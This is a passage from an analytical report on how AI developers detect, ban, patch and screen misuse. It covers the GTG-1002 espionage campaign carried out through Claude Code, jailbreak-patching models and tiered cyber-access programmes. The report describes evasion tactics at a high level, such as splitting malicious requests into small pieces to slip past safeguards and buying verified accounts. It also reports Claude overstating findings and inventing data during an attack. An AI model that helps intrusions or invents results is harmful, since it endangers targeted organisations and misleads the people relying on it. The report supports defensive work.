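The developer should watch for three days unless it could still find more than 30% of the remaining accounts a day after the first ban. In that case, it should ban the four accounts immediately and keep looking. The decision depends mainly on how much harder the group becomes to find after a ban.

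Doubling the harm from every account would double every total in the table, so the best choice would stay the same. How the harm is divided among the accounts matters more. If the four known accounts each did 30 units a day, watching for a single day would allow 126 units of harm, more than the 120 that the missed accounts would do after an immediate ban.

Monitoring misusers can reveal a great deal when they use the AI for paperwork. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Those reports exposed much of the operation. AI-generated propaganda was a minority of the operatives' work, so a ban probably did little to slow them down.

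However, some of what the operatives wrote was false. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. A developer that took such reports at face value would overestimate the group's reach.

A ban can come too late to stop misuse. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform already ran on local models, so the ban did not stop it. Banned users can also return. The operator of the life-science platform regained access to Claude within days of being banned, and its later activity showed that it had begun sending biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic might not have learned this otherwise.

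A developer can also block new registrations to make it harder for attackers to return. OpenAI did this with a scam campaign in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A broader block will turn away more innocent newcomers.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

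Each task looked legitimate in isolation, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

The speed of the attacks was a good reason not to leave known accounts open. In one example from the report, Claude took between one and four hours to go from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems. An account running continuously at that speed for ten days could have repeated the sequence at least 60 times.

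The report omits when the campaign began, how many accounts it used, and whether the early bans alerted the other operators. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed, or whether banning accounts in a different order would have prevented more harm.

Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign. A day later, it corrected its online summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

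Security specialists criticised the report on two main grounds. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that the report gave defenders no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as web addresses or files, that they could search for in their own systems. Security expert Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. That article also quotes a researcher who called the announcement a "marketing stunt".

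The other objection was that Anthropic had exaggerated how much the AI did by itself. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could get them to do. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that researchers had found that AI agents could not complete such tasks without human input and were not much better than older hacking tools.

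The complaint about indicators matters more for designing a response. Other companies can learn from a public warning that a danger exists, but without indicators they have little help in finding it. Anthropic did share information privately with some of those affected, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several campaigns.

The argument about how autonomously Claude acted is hard to settle because only Anthropic has the full records of how the group used it. The company reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results. Even if people did more of the work than Anthropic estimated, the company would still have needed to ban the accounts and warn the targets.

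### A fraud hidden in ordinary conversation

A fraud that Anthropic found in April 2026 needed a different response. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

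| | GTG-1002 | Dating apps |
|---|---|---|
| Known targets | About 30 organisations | At least 25,000 people |
| How single requests looked | Like legitimate technical work | Like ordinary role-play |
| Likely result of another day's delay | More attempted break-ins | About 170,000 more messages |
| Who could act on a warning | The targets and the authorities | Other AI developers, Apple and Google |

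A better classifier for single messages would not have solved the problem, because no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. Long surveillance would also have been hard to justify. The studio treated each victim in much the same way, so another week of watching would probably have taught Anthropic little while exposing people to more than a million further messages.

Sharing warnings mattered more in this case because the studio used other companies' models to edit images and suggest replies. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies and told Apple and Google how the apps avoided their reviews. It also published web domains linked to the operation. Anthropic issued the public warning on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, about five months after the activity.

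### Whether patching can ever finish

Each campaign can show a developer something to repair. Majumdar and Chavan work out when repeated discovery and repair will eventually close every weakness. Their main result needs a fixed, finite list of *N* possible attacks and three assumptions:

- In every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability *ε* of being found, whatever happened before.
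- The developer successfully repairs every attack it finds by the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

Under these assumptions, an attack survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance that at least one attack survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

*N*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

This shrinks towards zero, so the developer will eventually finish. The argument works even if the attacks or rounds are not independent.

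With 1,000 attacks and a 5% discovery chance, the bound falls to 1% after 225 rounds, so the developer can then be 99% confident that it has closed every attack. Majumdar and Chavan also give a simpler, slightly more cautious formula, which gives 231 rounds: ln(*N*/*δ*)/*ε*, where *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. Ten times as many attacks would add only about 45 rounds, but halving the discovery chance would roughly double the number of rounds.

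A 5% chance of finding every attack in every round is demanding. If testers instead try one attack per round, chosen at random from the 1,000, each attack has only a 0.1% chance of being tried. The average time to find and repair them all is then

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000),

or about 7,485 rounds. The last attack alone takes an average of 1,000 rounds, because almost every test repeats something already repaired.

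Now suppose the attacks fall into 50 equal families, and finding one member lets the developer repair the whole family. The average falls to 50 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50), or about 225 rounds. A developer should therefore find and repair the cause that related jailbreaks share, provided the broader repair does not block too many legitimate requests.

### Why a growing system may never be fully covered

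Developers keep adding features, such as longer conversations and new tools, that make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if every new attack has some fixed chance of being discovered in each round, the developer will eventually repair each one. But it may never have all of them repaired at the same time.

For example, suppose ten new attacks become possible in each round, and the developer finds and repairs 5% of the open ones. The number of open attacks settles at about 200, because the developer then repairs ten per round, as many as arrive. Each attack stays open for only 20 rounds on average, but a misuser still has about 200 to look for in any round.

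Testers can also lose interest in old attacks. If their chance of finding a particular attack in round *t* is 1/*t* from the second round onwards, they will eventually find it. If the chance is 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>, there is a 50% chance that they never find it, however long testing continues. A developer should therefore keep some testing effort on older parts of the system.

Even 99% coverage of 1,000 attacks leaves ten that work, and a misuser needs only one. The coverage result also does not count harm done before discovery. A developer that learns of an attack from an incident can prevent a repeat but cannot undo the harm to the first victim.

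### Repairs that fail or come undone

Imperfect patches slow the developer's progress but don't stop it, as long as a failed patch leaves earlier repairs intact. If the developer has a 5% chance of finding each attack in a round and its patch works 60% of the time, each attack has a 3% chance of being repaired per round. Ensuring at least a 99% chance of repairing all 1,000 attacks then takes 378 rounds instead of 225. The 60% success rate must hold for every attack the developer finds, because an average of 60% could include a few attacks that nobody can repair.

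Lost repairs are worse because they can prevent the work from ever finishing. Majumdar and Chavan cite research showing that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Suppose each update undoes 0.5% of earlier repairs, while the developer finds and repairs 5% of open attacks per round. About 91 of 1,000 attacks will then be open at any time. Cutting the loss to 0.1% reduces this to about 20. (These rates are illustrative.)

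To catch such losses, the developer can keep a growing list of attacks that every new version must block, and a second list of legitimate requests it must allow. Without the second list, a filter that blocked everything would pass. Majumdar and Chavan built a small demonstration of such automated checks, but it doesn't show how a system would handle attacks missing from the list.

A single retest in which the jailbreak fails is also weak evidence that the fix works, because a model may respond differently each time. A jailbreak that still works 5% of the time has a 95% chance of failing in a single test. It would have to fail 59 independent tests in a row for the developer to be 95% confident that its success rate is below 5%.

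### How well rapid patching works

Peng, Michael and colleagues tested quick repairs to jailbreak defences in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, used a language model to write similar examples, and adapted the defences to them. The best method was to retrain a classifier that screens requests. This cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same kinds and more than 15 for a set of less similar ones.

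The difference between those two figures matters to a persistent misuser. If a jailbreak worked 48% of the time before the repair (an illustrative rate), the two factors would reduce this to 0.2% and 3.2%. A misuser would need an average of 500 attempts to succeed once at the first rate, but only about 31 at the second, if attempts are independent. The method needs an example to start from, so it cannot help with a jailbreak the developer has not noticed.

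The UK AI Security Institute's results from 2025 and 2026, described earlier, suggest that developers are better at blocking a known jailbreak than at blocking all the jailbreaks related to it. When a public jailbreak stopped working, the institute's experts still found a new one, though it took them hours instead of minutes. The institute also expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had dealt with in GPT-5.6.

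In a real case described in Anthropic's 2026 report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building surveillance software, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller pieces over later sessions. These results show that patched systems can remain vulnerable, but they do not include repair times, which a developer needs to decide how much to spend on faster repair.

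### Learning from a series of attackers

Developers can also use each round to learn which misusers they face. Balcan, Blum and colleagues model this problem as a repeated Stackelberg game in *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015). In each round, the defender commits to a random schedule of protection, and an attacker from a known list of types plays a best response. The types can arrive in any order, including the order that is worst for the defender.

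The defender's *regret* is its total loss minus the loss it would have had from the best single schedule, chosen in hindsight. The researchers designed methods whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

How fast the defender learns depends on what it can observe. If it learns the attacker's type after each round, the guaranteed limit on total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the limit on average regret per round to a tenth. If it sees only which target the attacker chose, the limit on total regret grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, and the same increase cuts the limit on the average only to about a fifth. Investigations that identify the people behind an attack can therefore help a developer choose better defences against later attacks.

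Low regret does not guarantee low harm, because even the best fixed schedule may be poor. The method also needs a list of possible misuser types, so a new type can invalidate it. Like the earlier method of Letchford and colleagues, it assumes that no attacker deliberately misleads the defender.

Misusers also learn from each round. Anthropic describes an AI laboratory that tried to copy Claude's reasoning without permission. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, then ran a larger campaign using the few approaches that had worked. A developer that notices such testing early can fix the weaknesses it reveals before the main attack.

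### Attackers who fake their type

When a developer tries to learn about a misuser from their behaviour, the misuser can exploit this by behaving like someone else. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes an unguarded target. The attacker gains 3 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B, and nothing from a guarded target.

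If the defender knows this, it guards A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. The attacker expects 0.75 from either target and, by the friendly tie-breaking rule, attacks A. The defender's expected loss is 0.25.

Suppose the attacker acts as if A and B were worth the same. The defender learns this false preference and guards each target half the time. The attacker strikes A and expects 1.5, twice as much as before, while the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5. The attacker can keep up the act indefinitely, because someone who really valued the targets equally could behave the same way.

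Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in this class of security games can always do as well as possible by steering the defender towards the defender's own *maximin* strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. The defender could have worked out that strategy from its own payoffs, so its learning would have been pointless.

Their remedy is for the defender to commit to a policy, a rule that sets its strategy for each attacker type it might infer. For example, when the attacker appears to value both targets equally, the defender could guard A 50% of the time and B 49%. To keep appearing to value them equally, the attacker must now strike B, where its expected payoff is 0.51. It would get 0.75 by behaving honestly, so it has no reason to pretend in this way.

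In randomly generated games, such policies reduced the defender's losses significantly compared with ignoring the deception. But the model assumes that the attacker keeps up the same pretence throughout. A misuser with many accounts could use some to create a false impression and others for the real attack. The developer would have to link the accounts to notice the contradiction, and it should give less weight to behaviour that a misuser can easily fake.

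### When to escalate, restrict or relax

The developer should write its rules before a campaign begins, because the people handling an incident will be under pressure to keep the service running.

| What the developer sees | Response |
|---|---|
| Several suspicious accounts share two unrelated signs | Escalate to human investigators |
| Known accounts could do serious, irreversible harm within a day | Block them first, then look for others |
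| An attack that was repaired earlier works again | Withdraw the latest update if possible, and repeat the old tests |
| New versions of the same attack keep appearing after patches | Look for a common cause and consider restricting the feature |
| Forecast risk will cross the agreed threshold before a repair is ready | Restrict access |
| The weakness is repaired and repeated tests find nothing | Relax the restriction in stages |

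When the risk is below the threshold, whether to restrict a feature depends partly on how long the repair will take. As an illustration, suppose a restriction would prevent 30 units of harm a day but deprive legitimate users of 20 units of benefit a day, and that introducing and later removing it would cause a one-time loss of 40 units. The net benefit is 10 units a day before that loss, so the restriction is worth imposing only if the repair will take more than four days. Engineers often underestimate repair times, so the developer should base its estimate on how long its past repairs took.

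Some changes can follow a schedule. In the model by Li and colleagues, an attacker gains only if the attack succeeds before the defender next changes its system. Suppose a new attack takes ten days to develop and then does 5 units of harm a day until the next change. If the developer loses 20 units with each change, changing every ten days loses it an average of 2 units a day, compared with 4 for changing every 30 days. If it loses 60 units with each change, it should leave the system alone until it has a particular attack to stop. This reasoning applies only to changes that force the misuser to start again.

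Deciding whether to relax a measure is harder, because a quiet month may mean the threat has gone or the measure is deterring people. The developer can test this by removing the measure for a random sample of accounts. If reliable monitoring finds no misuse among 3,000 of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the misuse rate under those conditions is below about one in 1,000. Even that rate may be too high for severe harm, and misusers who don't know about the change may not have tried again yet.

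The developer should also avoid lifting restrictions on a predictable schedule. If it always lifts them after 30 quiet days, a patient group can wait 30 days and then resume. The developer could instead vary the length of the quiet period, relax the restrictions for a few accounts at a time, and keep the old restrictions ready to restore.

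## Giving different users different access

When a developer restricts a feature, legitimate users lose it along with misusers. The developer can avoid some of that loss by offering different versions of a model to different people. Misusers won't identify themselves, so the developer has to set terms that only legitimate users will want to accept.

### Screening

Economists call this screening. One party lacks information about the other, so it offers a choice of terms and learns something from what the other party chooses. The developer is again a Stackelberg leader. It publishes the requirements for each access tier, and each type of user plays a best response.

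Suppose a legitimate user values a capability at 100 and loses 10 in fees, time and privacy by verifying their identity. A misuser values it at 30 and would lose 50 by passing the check falsely. (The numbers in this example and its variations are illustrative.) The legitimate user gains 90 overall by applying, while the misuser would lose 20 overall and so stays out. The check separates the two types without the developer having to guess anyone's intentions. If passing falsely became easier and the misuser lost only 20 by doing so, they would gain 10 overall by applying, and the check would no longer separate the two types.

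The access terms work if legitimate users gain more from the tier than they lose by going through the check, and misusers gain less than they lose. The gain also depends on what users could get elsewhere. If the tier is worth 30 to a misuser who could get 15 from an open-weight model, it adds only 15, so even a loss of 20 from the check would keep them out.

Misusers may stay away because the check is harder for them than for legitimate users, or because they value the capability less. If false verification costs 20, a flat fee of 15 for everyone would raise the misuser's total cost to 35 and deter them, while the legitimate user would still gain 75. But a fee cannot keep out an extortionist who hopes for a million-dollar ransom, because that person would pay more than most hospitals' security teams could afford.

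### Stolen accounts, insiders and people who cannot verify

A misuser can avoid the identity check by buying an account that someone else has verified. If stolen accounts sell for 15, the misuser in the example gains 15 however strict the check is. A developer that improves its document checks but neglects account security may therefore achieve nothing.

An insider, such as an employee of a security firm who turns to extortion, has genuine credentials and can pass verification with no extra effort or expense. Only the fear of getting caught can deter them. If the capability is worth 30 to the insider and getting caught would end a career worth 400, the chance of getting caught must be at least 7.5% to deter them. Verification still helps a little, because a named employee has more to lose than an anonymous account holder.

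Some legitimate users have no way to verify, perhaps because they are retired, self-employed, or living in a country whose documents the developer doesn't accept. Suppose there are 1,000 legitimate users, 100 of whom cannot verify, and 20 misusers who would each do 2,000 units of harm.

| Who gets the capability | Benefit to legitimate users | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
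| Everybody | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Verified users, false verification costs 50 | 81,000 | 0 | 81,000 |
| Verified users, false verification costs 20 | 81,000 | 40,000 | 41,000 |

Legitimate users lose 19,000 units because of the check, 10,000 among those it excludes and 9,000 among those who go through it. The check is worth having if it stops at least ten of the 20 misusers, but not if it stops none.

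A developer therefore needs to track what false verification costs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of companies with revenue above $1 billion had faced AI-generated documents or deepfake-related attacks in the previous year. The survey, which Trulioo, a company that sells identity checks, helped produce, doesn't show how often the attacks worked or what they cost.

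### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

In August 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model's cyber capability had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in its safety framework. Days later it expanded Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted security workers models with fewer refusals. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak set out the programme's tiers in late November.

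| Tier | Who can apply | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue members do get fewer refusals on some other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Individual applicants must pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal. OpenAI forbids members from reselling access. Administrators can also limit access to particular staff, which reduces the number of insiders who could misuse it.

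OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports what share of requests for advanced, often offensive cyber work its models completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but its training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests, so users need Red for most of this work.

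That helps justify lighter checks for Blue, since a misuser who gains access gets little of the most dangerous help. But Blue's limits also frustrate honest users. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

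The Next Web points out that OpenAI's framework covers what a model can do, not who can use it. The framework allowed the release of GPT-5.6-Cyber because OpenAI judged the model to be below Critical. But a stolen Red account is far more useful to a criminal than a stolen standard one, so a framework for tiered access should also set standards for admitting and monitoring users.

Subsidies can weaken screening by making false verification worthwhile. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which should help organisations that could not otherwise afford the models. But in the earlier example, if a credit were worth 25 to any member, the misuser would gain 55 by entering instead of 30, which is more than the 50 that false verification costs. A developer that gives away credits should check recipients more carefully or limit what they can spend the credits on.

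### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered a single model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers send risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards lifted. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both followed the same pattern in September and November.

Sending a request to a weaker model is milder than refusing it. A legitimate user who gets an adequate answer from the weaker model has less reason to apply for Mythos, so fewer people have to go through verification.

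In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such cyber capabilities. About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes the company as saying that months of improvement had made the safeguards robust enough. More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. By the rule given earlier for tests that find nothing, that result is still compatible with one universal jailbreak about every 333 hours.

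In October, Anthropic divided access for security work into three tiers. It tested them on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten multistage cyber challenges, making five attempts at each. Help Net Security reported the results in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Who may qualify | Review time | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Anyone | None | Safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt |
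| Defense Access | Security teams and some individual researchers | A few days | Safeguards blocked 46, and 4 succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that run authorised attack tests | A few weeks | No blocks, and 34 succeeded |

The third tier, Specialized Access, is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without safeguards as 67.6%, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. On tasks like those in the test, however, a misuser who got in would have nearly the model's full ability, and only monitoring would be left to stop them.

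### Approvals, refusals and misuse

These tests show that the safeguards differ between tiers, but not that the right people are in each tier. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many applicants the developer rejects, how many of those were legitimate, and how many approved users it later catches misusing the model. Neither OpenAI's announcement and help page nor Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives any of these numbers. OpenAI has said only that Daybreak's members number in the "thousands".

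A random audit could give part of the answer. If a developer examined 300 members and found no misuse, a programme of 3,000 people (an illustrative size) could still contain nearly 30 misusers under the 95% limit used earlier.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that means they still stop every harmful request that the old ones stopped, and the traffic was similar, then more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were false refusals. If some of the requests no longer blocked were harmful, the safeguards have become weaker in that respect. Anthropic could settle the question by having people review a sample of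 the requests that only Fable 5.1 blocked.

Vetted access has also produced benefits. Organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The total comes from a survey of some of these organisations, which categorised their findings differently, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards repairing it.

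### Matching credentials to subjects

Wybitul (2025) makes the general case for this kind of system in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. A safeguard that reads only the text cannot settle the "gray zone" requests described earlier, because a misuser can easily invent an innocent purpose. A misuser would find it harder to fake an institution's confirmation that they work there.

The proposed system sorts each answer into a risk category and checks whether the user has the credentials for it. If somebody asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, the model starts to answer, but the system detects advanced virology and stops the answer unless the user belongs to, say, a recognised research facility. Users need no credentials for everyday subjects, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

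Wybitul proposes starting with two tiers of access. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity, an outside company would check the user's work email address and ask the institution to confirm the affiliation. The requirements would be public so that people could qualify in advance.

A separate classifier could detect the risky subjects, but it might be less capable than the model it monitors. Wybitul suggests building the detector into the model using gradient routing, a training method that confines what the model learns from chosen examples to one part of the network. The developer would train a small module on advanced virology, and the model would learn to switch the module on when it needed that knowledge. Switching the module on would trigger the credential check. Researchers have tried gradient routing on smaller models, but nobody has shown that this design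 works in a large one. The developer would also have to choose the risk categories before training.

Despite the paper's title, Wybitul calls the framework a first step and acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and false positives. In borderline cases the system would answer and keep a record for later review, so a misuser could still get help. A more basic weakness is that an affiliation is poor evidence of intent. A large university may have thousands of people who could pass the check, and any of them could misuse the access or lose their password.

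### Releasing a model to defenders first

A developer can also give some users a new model before the rest. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this choice for AI that can help people both repair and exploit software flaws. The AI developer moves first, and the other two players are an attacker and the software's maintainers.

The developer chooses *W*, the number of weeks for which only the maintainers have the new model. If *W* is zero, everyone gets it at the same time. Under an embargo, nobody gets it. Each week, each side can try one step. The maintainers have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can work backwards from the published patch.

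Shipping always works. Each of the other steps succeeds in a given week with a probability *κ* that depends on the player's AI model, so it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The averages below add up the steps, using the paper's rates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview. They leave out the attacker's route through the published patch.

| Who has the newer model | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the attacker is ready |
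|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both sides | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Maintainers only | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Giving both sides the newer model speeds up the patch, but it speeds up the attacker more, so the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the maintainers have the newer model, the patch ships about one and a half weeks before the attacker is ready.

The full game gives a similar result. When both sides upgraded together through five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the maintainers' payoff barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6 while the maintainers used Mythos Preview, the maintainers' payoff improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26.

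Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the maintainers' longer list of steps. But with the rates for GPT-4o, the maintainers would ship the patch after 34.7 weeks on average, before the attacker was ready at 39.3 weeks. The advantage therefore also depends on which steps a new model speeds up. A model that mainly helped people write and test patches might be safe to give to everyone at once.

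### What delay costs

The developer in this game wants to maximise

*u*(*W*) − *cW*,

where *u*(*W*) is the maintainers' payoff and *c* is the loss from withholding the model for another week. With *c* at 0.05 and two flaws to repair, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it improves the maintainers' payoff by 3.48 and loses 1.2 through delay, for a net gain of 2.28. An embargo for the game's full 48 weeks would lose 2.4 through delay without giving the maintainers any lead.

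The 24-week figure is a poor guide to an actual release date. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no public data to estimate *c* from. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from benchmark results while playing a panel of five security experts, and five roles played by one model may share the same errors. When the researchers varied those rates within the panel's range of disagreement, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases. That supports early access in general more than any particular length.

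The game also treats all maintainers as a single player with early access, but real programmes admit only some of them. As a rough estimate, suppose the benefit is proportional to the share of vulnerable software that the early users maintain. A 24-week window is then worthwhile only if they maintain at least 34% of it (1.2/3.48). When Glasswing had about 200 members, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks similarly objected that so few organisations having a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry".

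The game has no rival developers, but in practice a rival can end the maintainers' lead early by releasing an equally capable model to everyone. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* models firms that gain by releasing first, and finds that they release earlier than would be best for society. A developer that waits when its rivals don't may lose customers and give maintainers only a few weeks' lead.

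Access tiers can reduce the drawbacks of delaying a model's release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a more capable model with restricted cyber abilities, to the public. Ordinary users waited only about two months, while vetted security teams kept their advantage. That advantage lasts only while Fable's safeguards hold, because a universal jailbreak would give attackers the same abilities at once.

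### Privacy, fairness and power

Verified users give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. A security firm's requests may describe unpatched flaws in its clients' systems, so these records could attract thieves. Anthropic plans to let some companies keep the data on infrastructure they control while automated checks run there. Wybitul also suggests that an outside verifier could confirm users' identities without giving their documents to the developer.

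Early access has favoured large organisations and Americans. Most of the first 50 or so Glasswing members were based in the US, and Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that banks, regulators and governments elsewhere were concerned. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Individual researchers still cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, although some of them do the same work as the firms that can.

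Deciding who gets access also gives developers power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Governments share that power. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 under US export controls, then restored it for some US organisations once the government approved. A security team that depends on such a model could lose it in the middle of an incident. Published criteria, reasons for each rejection and appeals to someone outside the company would limit the developer's discretion, but they would not protect customers from a government order.

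Whether less misuse justifies these losses depends partly on what misusers can get elsewhere. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls "fall apart" once models become widely available. Suppose 15 of the 20 misusers in the example could do the same harm with an open-weight model. The check would then prevent only 10,000 units of harm while legitimate users would lose 19,000, so the developer should drop it or make it much easier to pass. If each user who verified lost 2 units instead of 10, and only 20 people were unable to verify, legitimate users would lose 3,960 and the check would be worth keeping.
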